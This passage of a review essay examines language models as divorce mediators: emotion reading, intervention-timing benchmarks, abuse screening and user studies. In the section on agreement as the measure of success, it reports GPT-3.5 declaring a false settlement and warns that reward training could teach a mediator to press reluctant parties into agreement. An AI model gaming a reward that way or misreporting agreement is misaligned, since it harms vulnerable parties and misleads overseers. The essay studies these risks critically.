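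The researchers used a score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the emotions the author ticked and penalises adding others. The models scored 0.40, strangers who shared the author's age group, gender and race scored 0.32, and strangers who differed on at least two of these scored 0.28. The models beat people on most emotions, although people from the author's own group did as well or better on sadness and grief. Both models and people did badly on relief, one of the three explanations of Jon's reply.

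This comparison doesn't measure felt emotion either, because the writers ticked what they thought their post expressed. Many chose "neutral" for posts that sounded emotional to everyone else. Self-reports also have problems. In El-Tawil and colleagues' study, observers agreed much better with speakers in a collection where the speakers had rated themselves after watching their own recordings. The scenes were acted, which probably helped, but people who watch themselves on video may also start to judge their feelings as an observer would.

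A wrong label can also be persuasive. Shu and colleagues took 213 posts on which GPT-4o had disagreed with the writer about the basic emotion, and showed three experts the model's word and the writer's without saying which was which. By majority vote, the experts preferred the model's word 97 times and the writer's 89 times. They were unanimous on barely a third of the posts. They tended to choose the model's word for its precision or its fit with emotion theory, and the writer's for its fit with the rest of the story. A mediator will probably find a plausible label hard to doubt.

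These tests suggest that a good language model reads the emotion in a short text at least as well as an ordinary stranger. They don't show that it would do better than a professional mediator, because none of them included mediators, who meet the parties, hear their voices and can ask what they meant.

### Culture and group

Li and colleagues' comparison suggests that people are slightly better at judging the feelings of others like themselves, which is a problem for human mediators as well as for machines. Telling the models the writer's age, gender and race made almost no practical difference.

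Faces raise a similar difficulty. The study of reactions to videos found that people in Japan made many of the same facial movements as people in North America and Europe in response to similar experiences, but at a different intensity. A system trained on one population could therefore misjudge how strongly someone from another feels.

Bias against particular groups would do more harm than random error, because a mediator has to be impartial. Rakshit and colleagues warn that a model might label some groups "angry" more readily and so treat them unfairly. They found little sign of this by gender or culture in their data, but their disputes were all in English and all about a jersey. Hale and Gratch recruited only people living in the United States, and they warn that a model's labels may reflect a Western outlook. Before using such a tool in a divorce between people from two cultures, a mediation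 service would need to know its error rate for each culture, which these studies don't provide.

### What four words can support

A machine reading Mara and Jon's chat can accurately report that Jon's reply is short, comes straight after a run of sharp messages, and gives up the home and the dog without mentioning either or saying what he wants. These observations justify doubting that he has made a considered decision, but they don't show whether he is relieved, resigned or afraid. Asking the machine for a single label would hide that uncertainty.

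So the machine would do better to report what happened in the chat than to infer a feeling. An observation such as "Jon agreed without commenting on the terms" gives the mediator a reason to ask, and the mediator can check it against the chat. A score such as "Jon: fear, 0.7" may be of very little use, judging by the jersey dispute, although it looks more informative.

Asking Jon would still have advantages even if machines became better at inferring feelings. He knows things that aren't in the text, he can correct a misunderstanding, and he decides how much to reveal. The question doesn't have to be about his feelings. "How would this division work for you in six months?" would probably get different answers from a man who is glad to have the savings and a man who has given up. Fear is harder to bring out, and detecting coercion takes more than one question. The mediator should at least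 ask in private. If the mediator asks both parties privately before every agreement, Mara has no reason to wonder what prompted the question.

### Consent to being read

Consent to mediation does not cover having a machine continuously estimate a party's emotions. Human mediators also form impressions of how the parties feel without asking for separate consent, but a machine can score every message, including those a tired mediator would have skimmed, and keep the scores. The European Union bans most emotion recognition at work, and consent matters even where the practice is legal.

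Jon's consent would mean little unless he knew which signals the system reads, who sees the results, and how long they are kept. He would also have to be free to refuse, which is difficult in front of the other party. If Mara accepts and he declines, he may look as though he has something to hide. The mediator would also receive readings of Mara alone, which would treat the two parties unequally. A service could reduce both problems by asking each of them separately and switching the feature off for both if either says no, without revealing who refused.

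The harm a reading can do depends on who sees it. If a wrong reading appears in a private note to the mediator, the mediator can ignore it. Suppose the machine instead writes in the shared chat that Jon seems frightened. If he is only tired, Mara has just seen a supposedly neutral third party imply that she is a bully, and she may stop trusting the process. If he is frightened, the message has revealed his fear to the person he is afraid of. The safest thing he can do is deny it, which will make it harder for him to tell the truth later.

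A stored label can harm a party later. A mediator's hunch that Jon was relieved is usually forgotten after the session, and anyone who hears about it knows it was a hunch, but a record that reads "relief, 0.8" looks like a measurement. If Jon later says he agreed under pressure, and the record is no longer confidential, Mara's lawyer could use it as evidence that he was content.

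## Can a machine decide when to intervene?

A mediator who notices that Jon's reply is ambiguous still has to decide whether to say anything, and when. A language model can make that decision too, and researchers have built several standard tests to score how well it does. The models usually moved the parties closer to agreement in these tests, but many spoke too early or too often. The tests treat agreement as success, so a model could score well by letting Jon give in.

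### Too early and too late

A mediator who speaks too early can deprive the parties of the chance to settle the dispute themselves. If Mara complains about the dog and a machine immediately proposes a schedule for sharing it, she and Jon are left to accept or reject that schedule instead of working one out. The machine may also have spoken just as Jon was about to say what he wanted. *Jarvis* (2026), which presents an AI agent for spoken group conversations, points out that a spoken contribution takes shared time and displaces whoever might have spoken next.

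Waiting also has a drawback, because each time Mara repeats that she is keeping the home, she will find it harder to back down without embarrassment. Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate*, describe the same trade-off in online discussions, where a facilitator can frustrate people by interrupting too often or let the argument escalate by waiting too long.

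A mediator can ask the right question at the wrong time, but there is seldom only one right time. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) reports that the same message can suit several points in a conversation, and that people are more likely to disagree about the timing when a message does.

### Speak or stay silent

Most of these machine mediators work in two steps. After each message from a party, the program gives the model the background to the dispute and the conversation so far, and prompts it to decide whether to intervene. If it decides to, a second prompt instructs it to write the message. Otherwise, the parties carry on.

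In *SoCRATES*, Yun, Park and colleagues (2026) told their models to speak if the talks had stalled or drifted, emotional tension was rising, or the model could clear up a misunderstanding or help with a question somebody had asked. The models had to stay silent if the conversation was flowing well, the parties were having a personal exchange, or the model was unsure. These rules are sensible for avoiding needless interruptions, but they would probably keep a model silent after Jon's reply, which looks like smooth progress. Even a model that had doubts about him would have to stay silent, because it would be unsure.

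Other designs use a score instead of a yes-or-no judgement. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), the system scores possible interventions, such as a summary or a nudge, and speaks only if the highest score passes a threshold. Hale and Gratch's mediator for human disputants also used a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes a mediator intervene more often, so this setting largely determines how much the parties can work out alone.

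The facilitator in *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) spoke at fixed intervals during a ten-minute group discussion, so it didn't have to decide when to intervene. It made no recommendations, so that the group would feel the decision was its own. Fixed timing is predictable, but it can't respond to a reply like Jon's.

### Do models pick the right moment?

Real disputes have no correct answer for when to intervene, so Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CC-Mediation*, created conversations with a built-in answer. GPT-4o-mini played two people from different countries who chat harmlessly until an instruction at a random turn makes them clash over a cultural value. A model then read a ten-turn conversation and named the turn at which a mediator should step in. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time.

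Six models picked the right turn to intervene in 11% to 36% of cases. Five of them mostly chose a turn that was too early, and the turns they chose contained fewer signs of conflict than the rest of the conversation. Lee and colleagues conclude that these models tended to pick early turns largely regardless of what people had said. Asking the models to reason step by step made five of the six worse.

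Training on 1,503 similar conversations fixed this almost completely, with three small models finding the right turn 92–98% of the time. But they may have learned to recognise the abrupt change that the instruction produces in GPT-4o-mini's writing. Mara and Jon's dispute has no such turn, because they were already in conflict when the chat began.

Tsirmpas and colleagues took six-comment excerpts from real discussions, from sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit and broadcast debates. They asked ten researchers in computational social science and six open models whether they would intervene. Most of the researchers usually preferred not to. The models chose to intervene much more often, typically to encourage or thank someone. In 36 excerpts, no researcher agreed with the majority of the models. In the five most extreme of these, people were recounting their experiences, not arguing.

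The models were better at recognising when human facilitators had stayed silent than at predicting when they had spoken. They intervened too often in Wikipedia disputes, where tempers were rising, and most intervened too rarely elsewhere. Tsirmpas and colleagues suspect that safety training has made the models oversensitive to hostile language. If so, a machine mediator would tend to respond to Mara's sharp messages and overlook Jon's quiet one. However, the study tested older models on short excerpts and compared them with researchers who were not mediators.

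### Forty disputes that would not settle

SoCRATES is the most thorough test of timing so far, because its models have to decide when to speak during a live exchange and then deal with the results. An AI search agent looked for real public disputes in eight areas: transactions, healthcare, the environment, business contracts, public policy, international relations, law, and conflict inside organisations. GPT-5.4 turned each dispute into a role-play with invented names and up to four topics. In one, a hospital operator wants to close a loss-making hospital, while a regulator wants to protect emergency care and jobs and hold the operator accountable for cutting services early.

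Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, played the parties. Each party had 100 points to divide among the topics by importance and wrote a private thought before every message. The mediator saw neither the points nor the thoughts. Yun and colleagues ran each scenario three times without a mediator and kept it only if all three runs ended in impasse. They stopped when they had 40 scenarios, five in each area.

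They then ran every scenario under 15 conditions. One was the original version. The others changed one thing at a time:

- the parties' approach to conflict (competing, avoiding or accommodating);
- the number of parties (three instead of two);
- the length of the dispute's history (five times as long);
- how easily each party became emotional (three combinations);
- the parties' cultural backgrounds (six combinations of American, Chinese and Korean).

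Eight models each mediated all 600 combinations, and Yun and colleagues compared every run with the same dispute without a mediator.

DeepSeek-V3.2 also judged each conversation after it ended. It identified the turns that dealt with each topic and rated how far the parties agreed at that point. Yun and colleagues averaged these ratings across topics to get an agreement score between 0 and 1 for every turn, then calculated three measures from the scores.

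**Timeliness** measures how soon the mediator speaks after agreement drops by at least 0.1. The mediator has ten turns to respond. If agreement drops at turn 12 and the mediator speaks at turn 15, it has used three of the ten turns and scores (1 − 3/10) × 100 = 70. An immediate response scores 100, and silence throughout the ten turns scores 0.

**Effectiveness** is the rise in agreement over the five turns after an intervention, as a percentage of the disagreement that remained before it. If agreement rises from 0.40 to 0.52, the parties have closed 0.12 of the 0.60 gap to full agreement, so the effectiveness is 0.12/0.60 × 100 = 20.

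**Consensus gain** applies the same idea to the whole dispute. If the talks end at 0.60 with a mediator and at 0.40 without one, the mediator has closed 0.20 of a gap of 0.60, and the gain is 33. A negative gain means the parties ended further apart than they would have without the mediator.

The models' average scores were as follows:

| Mediator | Timeliness | Spoke after this share of party turns | Consensus gain |
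|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.9 | 22.6% | 34.4 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 80.9 | 22.6% | 33.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.8 | 16.1% | 31.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 76.4 | 20.8% | 30.7 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 79.0 | 16.4% | 21.0 |
| Nemotron-3-120B | 72.0 | 14.6% | 20.4 |
| Solar-Pro-3 | 84.6 | 32.3% | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 84.6 | 31.1% | 15.7 |

Even the best model closed only about a third of the gap on average. The two models that responded soonest to disagreements were the least useful. They spoke after almost a third of the parties' messages, and a mediator who speaks that often will nearly always speak soon after a disagreement. But Nemotron-3-120B, which spoke least, also did poorly.

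The timeliness score is also the least robust of the three. When Yun and colleagues used a different model as the judge, the ranking of mediators by consensus gain stayed much the same, but the ranking by timeliness changed considerably.

The models did better than the average of a third in the original scenarios, which lacked the added difficulties. In three repeated runs of these, Qwen3-235B typically closed 56% of the gap. Results also varied widely across the eight subject areas, which did not include divorce. The eight models averaged 41 on transactions but only 17 on conflict inside organisations, where people often have to go on working together.

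Every model did worse when both parties were emotionally reactive. The models also did much worse with competing parties and, more surprisingly, with accommodating ones. The scoring formula may partly explain the result for accommodating parties. They may nearly agree without help, and because the formula divides by the small gap that remains, a slight setback becomes a large negative score.

The best time to intervene depended on the kind of conflict. When the parties were stubborn or emotional, intervening early, before positions hardened, worked best. With three parties or a long history, later interventions worked better, probably because a summary is more useful once there is more to summarise. A fixed rule such as "intervene early" would therefore fail in these more complicated disputes. GPT-5.4-mini timed its best interventions well in the stubborn and emotional disputes, and Qwen3-235B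 did so in the complicated ones.

### When speaking makes things worse

*ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark, shows more plainly that a mediator can do harm by speaking. It used six negotiation exercises from Harvard Law School's teaching materials, with Claude Sonnet 4 playing the parties, and compared talks with no mediator, a basic mediator and a "socially intelligent" one. The socially intelligent mediator looked for misunderstandings, strong emotions, faulty reasoning and failures to communicate. If a problem seemed urgent enough to intervene, it drafted three possible approaches, drawing on styles such as facilitative and evaluative mediation, and used the best.

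ProMediate defines success as the rise in agreement from the first ten turns to the last ten. With competitive parties, agreement rose by 6.8 points out of 100 without a mediator, 7.0 with the basic mediator and 10.7 with the socially intelligent one. But with parties who preferred to avoid contentious topics, it rose by 17.5 points without a mediator, 14.3 with the basic one and 13.3 with the socially intelligent one. Each figure is an average of 30 conversations, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Still, the pattern is plausible, because these parties were settling the easy topics first, and a mediator who keeps raising the hard ones may disrupt that.

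Speed also didn't help in a comparison of models on one scenario. Claude Sonnet 4 responded fastest and raised agreement least, while o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, responded slowest and raised agreement most.

*ProMediConv* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 972 real Chinese cases from published books, including family, labour and neighbourhood disputes. A language model rebuilt each case as a conversation that had to keep to the recorded facts. Models then mediated a sample of these disputes between simulated parties. The benchmark tests what a mediator says more than when it speaks, because a separate model chooses who talks next.

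ProMediConv counts a mediation as successful if a model acting as judge declares the dispute resolved within 20 turns. By that standard, Wei and colleagues' own mediator succeeded in 91% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 85%. These rates don't show that the two systems are far better than those in SoCRATES, which used newer models, because ProMediConv counts every resolution, including any that the parties might have reached alone. SoCRATES measures only what the mediator adds, in disputes that the parties had failed three times to resolve without one.

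Wei and colleagues also measured how far each party moved through four stages: denying any responsibility, admitting some of it, bargaining over details, and accepting a settlement. This is more informative than a success rate, but it still treats acceptance as the best possible outcome, so Jon's "fine, whatever you want" would probably count as the final stage.

### Simulated parties and mid-range models

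These benchmarks use simulated parties because real mediations are confidential and can't be repeated. Researchers have done some checks on the simulations. People comparing pairs of conversations correctly identified, 87% of the time, which DeepSeek-V3.2 party was meant to be more emotional. When Yun and colleagues had a different model play the parties for three of the mediators, the scores changed but the pattern of strengths and weaknesses stayed largely the same.

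Those checks show that the simulated parties behave consistently, but it is harder to say whether they behave like people in a real dispute. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentMediation, a system that simulates mediations of 330 real Chinese disputes. Legal experts compared its output with mediations that other experts had reconstructed from 20 case descriptions. On most points they saw no difference. Where they had a preference, they tended to find the simulated parties better at communicating and less offensive. This is worrying because a mediator's hardest clients communicate badly and cause offence.

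The simulated parties also have nothing to lose, so they cannot later regret a settlement as a person who gave up their home might. In SoCRATES, DeepSeek-V3.2 played the parties, judged the result and was one of the mediators, so a blind spot in that model could affect the whole test.

A SoCRATES mediator is also limited to adding messages to the shared conversation. It cannot hold a caucus, so it could not take Jon aside.

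The easiest way to improve this evidence is to test stronger models. SoCRATES used GPT-5.4 to write its scenarios but tested only small and mid-range models as mediators, including the smaller version of GPT-5.4. The other benchmarks used older models. None tested the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably do better. Within the Qwen family, the larger model's consensus gain was nearly twice the smaller one's, although size predicted gains poorly across families.

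*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* provides the closest evidence on a stronger model. GPT-5 wrote interventions for groups of real people, and its summaries, nudges and counterarguments helped them make more accurate decisions, whether it addressed everyone or wrote to each person privately. But the group members were trying to get an answer right and had no grievance against each other. So the low benchmark scores are weak evidence about what the best current models could do, and there is no good evidence yet that those models have mastered timing in a dispute.

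### Agreement as the measure of success

A better model would not solve the problem of what the score measures. Agreement is a reasonable thing to count because most people enter mediation wanting a settlement, and researchers can recognise one fairly reliably. Yun and colleagues chose it for that reason, but acknowledge that satisfaction, fair procedure, trust and emotional repair also matter and are harder to score. Satisfaction is indeed hard to score. When Chen and colleagues asked legal experts to rate how satisfied the parties in a simulated case were, the experts' agreement with one another was only 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

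People can agree for bad reasons. In AgentMediation, a mediation succeeds if every party accepts the final terms, and the parties then rate their satisfaction. When Chen and colleagues gave the parties no particular approach to conflict, 82% of cases settled, with an average satisfaction of 55 out of 100. When they told every party to put the others' interests first, 97% settled, but average satisfaction was 53. This group also had the lowest risk of a later lawsuit, as judged by a model, so a court that looked only at settlements and lawsuits would think these mediations the best. Chen and colleagues call this "surface-level consensus", in which the parties agree outwardly but remain dissatisfied. Lee and colleagues warn of a similar problem with their own scores, because a person who expresses acceptance may only be saving face or avoiding conflict.

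Good mediation can also lower agreement for a while. Liu and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01) between how skilful an intervention was and whether agreement rose after it. Sometimes the parties were too entrenched to respond. In other cases the mediator had brought a hidden disagreement into the open, which has to happen before anyone can resolve it.

Jon's case shows how the SoCRATES measures could go wrong. His reply raises agreement, so the mediator has no drop to respond to, and staying silent doesn't lower its timeliness score. Suppose agreement stands at 0.80 and the mediator asks Jon how the division would work for him in six months. He admits that he can't afford to give up the home, and agreement falls to 0.60. The intervention's effectiveness is (0.60 − 0.80)/0.20 × 100, or −100. If the talks recover later, the final score may too. But if they end in impasse because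 Jon has at last said what he needs, the mediator will score badly for asking its most useful question.

This matters more if developers use the score to train a mediator as well as test it. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward, and pressing a reluctant person is one way to obtain agreement. Without any intent to bully, the machine could learn to speak to whichever party gives way more easily, to praise concessions, or to write up the agreement before anyone has second thoughts.

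ProMediConv offers some evidence of this risk. Wei and colleagues trained their mediator on examples and then by reinforcement learning, using a model's judgement of whether the dispute was improving or resolved as the reward. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate, the share of disputes the model judged resolved, from 77% to 91%, but the parties' average movement towards acceptance hardly changed, from 0.97 to 0.99 of a stage.

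Wei and colleagues also describe "short-cut resolution", in which a mediator declares an agreement before it has dealt with everyone's claims. In their example, Mr Li's cat has bitten Mrs Qiu, and Mr Li accepts only part of the responsibility. The mediator replies that he bears the main responsibility, tells them both that they have agreed to compromise, and ends the session. The judge gave this conversation the full reward, as it did a longer one in which Mr Li accepted the terms.

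The mediator in that example was GPT-3.5, which Wei and colleagues had not trained on the reward, so the example shows that the judge can reward a false agreement, but not that training produced one. They also did not count threats, repeated urging or other signs of pressure. It is still unclear whether a system rewarded for agreement learns to press people into it, but there is good reason to expect this unless developers also measure something else. Human mediators who advertise their settlement rates face a similar temptation, but a machine that learned to press for agreement could do so in every case it handles.

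Developers could build a better test from material the simulations already produce. In SoCRATES, each party's points record what it cares about, and its private thoughts might show whether it accepts the terms willingly. A benchmark could compare the settlement with both. It could also include parties secretly instructed to give in out of fear, and credit the mediator for discovering this before recording an agreement, even if the talks then fail.

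## Should a machine screen for abuse or decide to stop a mediation?

Of the possible explanations for Jon's reply, fear is the most important for a mediator to catch. If he is afraid of Mara and nobody finds out, the mediation may turn what she has forced on him into a binding agreement. Asking him an unnecessary question when he is relieved would take only a minute of his time.

### Control that looks like agreement

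Coercive control is a sustained pattern of surveillance, isolation and rule-setting by which one partner gradually restricts the other's freedom to act, with or without physical violence. *Same violence, different answer* (Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) credits Stark (2007) with shifting researchers' attention from counting assaults to the victim's loss of liberty.

Coercive control can frighten people into silence, and it can also persuade them that they were wrong to object. Chang and colleagues built their study around a woman whose boyfriend wants to track her phone. She refused at first, but he told her that if she loved him she would have nothing to hide. She now blames herself for refusing and wants help writing him an apology. Anyone who saw only the apology would think the couple had settled their disagreement. Jon may not blame himself, but he may have learned over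 several years what happens when he contradicts Mara. If so, she doesn't need to threaten him in the chat.

Asking each person in private helps uncover such control, but the wording of the questions also matters. *Detecting Intimate Partner Violence in Family and Divorce Mediation* (Ballard, Holtzworth-Munroe and colleagues, 2011) cites an earlier study of couples in marital therapy. Only 6% of wives mentioned violence when asked on an intake form about their main marital problems. When asked directly about violence in separate interviews, 44% reported it, as did 53% on a questionnaire that listed specific acts. Some couples hadn't mentioned the violence because they didn't see it as a problem, or as the problem they had come about.

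### What mediators miss

Ballard and colleagues then tested mediators at two clinics in Indiana. In 30 cases, the parents filled in a one-page questionnaire about each other's behaviour over the past year, which the mediators did not see. At least one parent reported physical violence in 20 of the cases. After the mediation, the mediators classed 11 of those 20 cases as non-violent and six as violent, and were unsure or disagreed about three. Of the ten cases without reported violence, they classed eight as non-violent and were unsure about two.

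These mediators had training in partner violence, searched court and criminal records, and almost always spoke to each parent alone. But they asked general questions, such as how bad the fighting got. The sample is small, law students handled most of the cases, and a parent's report can be wrong. Still, the mediators missed a great deal that parents reported on a one-page questionnaire.

The best-documented set of such questions is the Mediator's Assessment of Safety Issues and Concerns (MASIC), an interview that a trained person holds with each party separately. Its 37 questions ask about specific acts, such as whether the other party ever hit, kicked or slapped them, and cover threats, stalking and coercive control as well as assault. *Detection of Intimate Partner Violence and Recommendation for Joint Family Mediation* (Rossi, Holtzworth-Munroe and colleagues, 2015) reports a study in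 which 741 people at a court programme in Washington, D.C., were randomly assigned to either the MASIC or a more general interview. Physical violence was reported by 55% of people on the MASIC and 39% in the general interview, and fear of the other party by 40% and 17%. The MASIC also identified more cases as high-risk (53% against 26%), meaning that they had at least three of four warning signs: violence, injury, fear and weapons.

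Detecting warning signs did not always rule out joint mediation, in which both parties sit in the same room. Of the 29 MASIC cases with all four signs, the official in charge still recommended joint mediation in 17.

A shorter version, the MASIC-S, is scored from 0 to 24. In *Comprehensive Guidance for Using the Mediator's Assessment of Safety Issues and Concerns-Short*, Applegate (2024) generally advises against in-person joint sessions at a score of 3 or more, or at any score above 0 if the person is currently afraid or has suffered severe injury. An answer of "don't know" counts as a yes. Even when both people score 0, she recommends that the mediator meet each of them separately before they finalise an agreement, and keep watching for abuse that neither disclosed.

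*New, Free IPV Screening Tool Can Help Ensure that Mediation is Safe* (Feinstein, 2023) cites a survey in which only 11% of family mediators had screened for abuse, or seen the results of screening, before the mediation.

### What language models detect

A machine could ask these questions itself or try to infer abuse from what the parties write, which is much harder. In *MentalManip* (2024), GPT-4 Turbo missed 127 of 399 manipulative conversations and wrongly flagged 73 of 184 others. Llama 2 missed only one manipulative conversation, but it flagged 574 of all 583. Models did even worse at naming the tactic. In *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), they found between 2% and 14% of the examples of denial, evasion, feigned innocence and rationalisation.

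Newer models can recognise control when someone describes it plainly, but some still help the person submit to it. Chang and colleagues sent the woman's request for an apology letter to seven models in nine languages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to write the letter every time. The other five wrote it in 30% of their English replies and 80% of their Chinese ones. One of them, DeepSeek V4 Flash, refused 84% of the time in English and 2% in Chinese. Two thirds of the letters came with advice that described the boyfriend's behaviour as controlling.

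The refusal rate also varied with the boyfriend's excuse. The five models refused 67% of requests in which he said he wanted to keep her safe, but only 45% when he said a former girlfriend had cheated on him or spoke only of love. This is a bad sign for mediation, where both parties often present themselves as the injured one. The study can't show how often the models would wrongly flag an ordinary couple, because every request described a controlling partner.

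*Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection* (Prama, Fudolig and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the partners' genders affect how models judge abuse. The researchers rewrote 475 Reddit posts about relationships with every combination of male and female partners, then had four models classify whether each version described abuse. OpenAI's model classified 12–17% of posts as abuse, depending on the genders, and Llama 4 classified 31–40%. Nobody had established which posts actually described abuse, but the two models' rates are too far apart for both to be accurate. All four models identified abuse less often when a woman mistreated a man than when a man mistreated a woman, by about four percentage points for OpenAI's model and under one for Llama 4 and Gemini 3. The results need checking, because Gemini's figures for male same-sex couples are identical to those for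 female same-sex couples on all ten questions.

Jon could be at a further disadvantage. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) found that emotion recognition systems miss more of the emotions men express, even when the writer's gender isn't given. All these tests also gave the models far more information than four words, and the jersey dispute suggested that a model can hardly recognise fear from so little.

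### A thousand couples

Suppose a service screens 1,000 couples, 200 of them in coercive relationships, and the screen correctly classifies 85% of the couples with coercion and 85% of those without. No study has shown that a machine can screen this accurately in mediation.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| No coercion | 120 | 680 | 800 |
| Total | 290 | 710 | 1,000 |

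Although the screen is "85% accurate", only 170 of the 290 couples it flags (59%) involve coercion. The other 120 are false alarms, because couples without coercion outnumber those with it four to one. If coercion affected only 40 couples in 1,000, the same screen would flag 178 couples, and only 34 of them (19%) would be true cases.

The true proportion of unsafe cases depends on how much coercive control a service thinks makes mediation unsafe. In the trial by Rossi and colleagues, 85% of those who took the MASIC reported some form of coercive control, so a service has to set this threshold before it can measure a screen's accuracy.

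The harm to the 120 couples flagged by mistake depends on what the service does next. A private conversation with each person takes a little time. Ending the mediation could send the couple to a slower and more expensive court case, and if the reason leaks, an innocent partner learns that a supposedly neutral service suspected them of abuse.

In each of the 30 missed couples, one person is bargaining with someone they fear, and the mediator sees no reason to slow down. That person may give up a home or savings, or be harmed later for something they said in the session. Rossi, Applegate and colleagues (2023) warn in *Intimate partner violence screening for separating or divorcing parents* that when there are children, the settlement may also require frequent contact, which allows the abuse to continue after the separation.

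Missing coercion is usually much worse than raising a false alarm, so it makes sense to accept more false alarms. Suppose a more sensitive setting catches 95% of coercion but correctly clears only 70% of the other couples. It would miss 10 coerced couples instead of 30, and wrongly flag 240 couples instead of 120. Each additional case caught therefore brings six more false alarms, which is worthwhile if an alarm leads to a private conversation but doubtful if it ends the mediation.

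### Telling a machine

The case for machine screening is stronger when the machine asks questions than when it draws inferences. A machine can ask everyone the same questions in the same words. Human judgement varies more. In Ballard and colleagues' study, two mediators reported on each of 29 cases and disagreed about violence in 7 of them. Some people may also feel less ashamed telling a machine about abuse.

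Simms, Kanengoni and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of data-collection method on reporting of common mental disorder symptoms*, compared tablet and paper questionnaires among 1,240 health workers in Zimbabwe. On some days, participants answered recorded questions on a tablet with headphones, and on other days they filled in a paper form and handed it to a research assistant. About 41% reported partner violence on the tablet, against 22% on paper. However, the tablet did not increase reports of sexual or severe physical violence, which matter most to a decision about mediation.

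Earlier results are mixed on whether women disclose more abuse to a computer. *Effectiveness of ICT-based intimate partner violence interventions*, a review, describes a study in which 250 women answered both a computer and a health professional. Of these women, 85 disclosed abuse to the computer and 67 to the professional. Twenty-four told only the computer, and a few told only the professional. In another study in the same review, women were less willing to tell a computer. *A comparison of the types of screening tool administration method* (2015) pooled several studies and found more disclosure by computer on average, but the range of uncertainty included no difference. These studies used fixed questionnaires, so a chatbot that improvises its questions might do better or worse.

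The main argument against screening people at home is that they may lack privacy. A controlling partner may read Jon's messages, sit beside him while he answers, or answer for him. Applegate advises remote screeners to confirm that the person is alone, suggest headphones, and agree on an emergency phrase such as "I feel faint". A chatbot could take the same steps, but it would have difficulty detecting that someone has walked into the room. The chat also leaves a record, and if Mara finds it, she may retaliate before anyone at the service has read it.

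A person who discloses abuse also needs someone who can respond at once, by calling the police, finding a shelter or just staying on the line. A machine that invites Jon to describe his fear at eleven at night and then tells him that a mediator will reply on Monday may leave him worse off than not asking at all.

Most of these problems come from the phone. A service could instead give each party a tablet and headphones in a private room at its office, with a trained person next door. That would keep the advantages of the questionnaire. The trained person could follow up on the answers and speak to anyone who would rather not tell a machine about abuse.

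### Raising an alarm, pausing and declaring a case safe

A service can let a machine raise an alarm, provided the alarm goes privately to a person who can act on it. A false alarm then leads to a conversation that a careful mediator would probably have held anyway. A missed case leaves the mediator no worse off than without the machine, unless the mediator takes the absence of an alarm as reassurance. A mediator who has seen no alarm in fifty good settlements will be inclined to trust the machine in the next one, so the private conversation before every agreement should go ahead whether or not there is an alarm. A machine that flags nearly everyone, as Llama 2 did, would not help, because people would soon ignore it.

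Pausing a session is riskier because both parties notice it. If the chat stops just after Jon's reply, Mara may conclude that he has complained about her. Applegate tells screeners never to suggest that a mediation is not going ahead because of something a party disclosed, and to say instead that mediation does not work for every case. A machine could use the same words, but the timing of the pause could still reveal that Jon had disclosed something. The service could avoid this by building a break into every mediation before the terms become final, and letting the machine bring the break forward or extend it. A party might learn to provoke pauses to stall, but a delay is usually easier to repair than an agreement made in fear.

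A person should decide whether a pause becomes permanent. Some people who have suffered abuse want to mediate rather than face the other person in court. A mediator may be able to make that safe enough by keeping the parties in separate rooms, having them arrive at different times, or letting a supporter attend. Others want to leave, and nobody should make them stay. A person has to work out with Jon whether to continue, and plan for how Mara may react if the mediation ends.

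The machine should not end its own pause either, because restarting the session amounts to declaring it safe. The assumed example offers a serious argument for letting the machine make that declaration, since 96% of the couples it does not flag are free of coercion. It would also miss only 30 of the 200 coerced couples, while mediators would miss 110 if they missed cases at the rate Ballard and colleagues found. But a service can use both, since a mediator can question the couples the machine has not flagged and find some of the 30 it missed.

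A false alarm is also easier to correct than a false declaration of safety, because it leads to a conversation in which a person can discover the error. A false declaration of safety prevents that conversation, so the error may never be found and staff may go on believing that the screen works. Coercion makes this worse, because if a frightened person gives calm answers, the machine would declare the case safe.

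Many services don't screen for abuse at all. For them, even a questionnaire given without an interviewer could be an improvement if people can answer it privately and someone follows up. If a person discloses no abuse, the result should read "reported no abuse" and never "safe to proceed", because the questionnaire records only what people choose to disclose.

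## How do people fare with a machine mediator?

In experiments, people usually like what a machine mediator writes, and some end up feeling calmer or more satisfied. But the experiments haven't shown that using one settles more disputes than leaving the parties alone, and none compared it with a trained mediator in a live dispute.

### Judging messages on paper

In the early tests, people judged a machine's messages but had no stake in the disputes. For *Robots in the Middle*, Tan, Westermann and colleagues (2024) invented 50 disputes of four messages each, about things such as noisy dogs and undelivered orders. For each dispute, a member of the team chose up to three types of intervention from a list of 13 in a Canadian government guide, then wrote a message to fit. GPT-4o made its own choice from the list, but wrote its message to fit the human's choice. Evaluators compared the results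 without knowing which were GPT-4o's.

Evaluators rated GPT-4o's message as good as or better than the human's in 84% of the disputes, and better in 60%. The human writers misunderstood the dispute more often, and they tended to assign blame or dictate a solution. In one case, B had posted a picture of A online and made fun of A for objecting. The human told B to delete it because keeping it was illegal. GPT-4o suggested that B post a picture they both found funny, and the evaluator preferred this. GPT-4o's suggestion is more polite, but it doesn't consider that A may be entitled to say no.

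GPT-4o had a much smaller advantage in choosing the type of intervention. The evaluators preferred its choice in 22 disputes and the human's in 19, with nine ties. Tan and colleagues report that GPT-4o's choice was better or equal in 62% of disputes, but by the same measure the humans scored 56%.

None of the writers or evaluators had trained in mediation, and none was a native English speaker, so fluent English may have influenced the evaluations heavily. The intervention always came after the fourth message, and nobody saw how the parties would have replied.

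### The Habermas Machine

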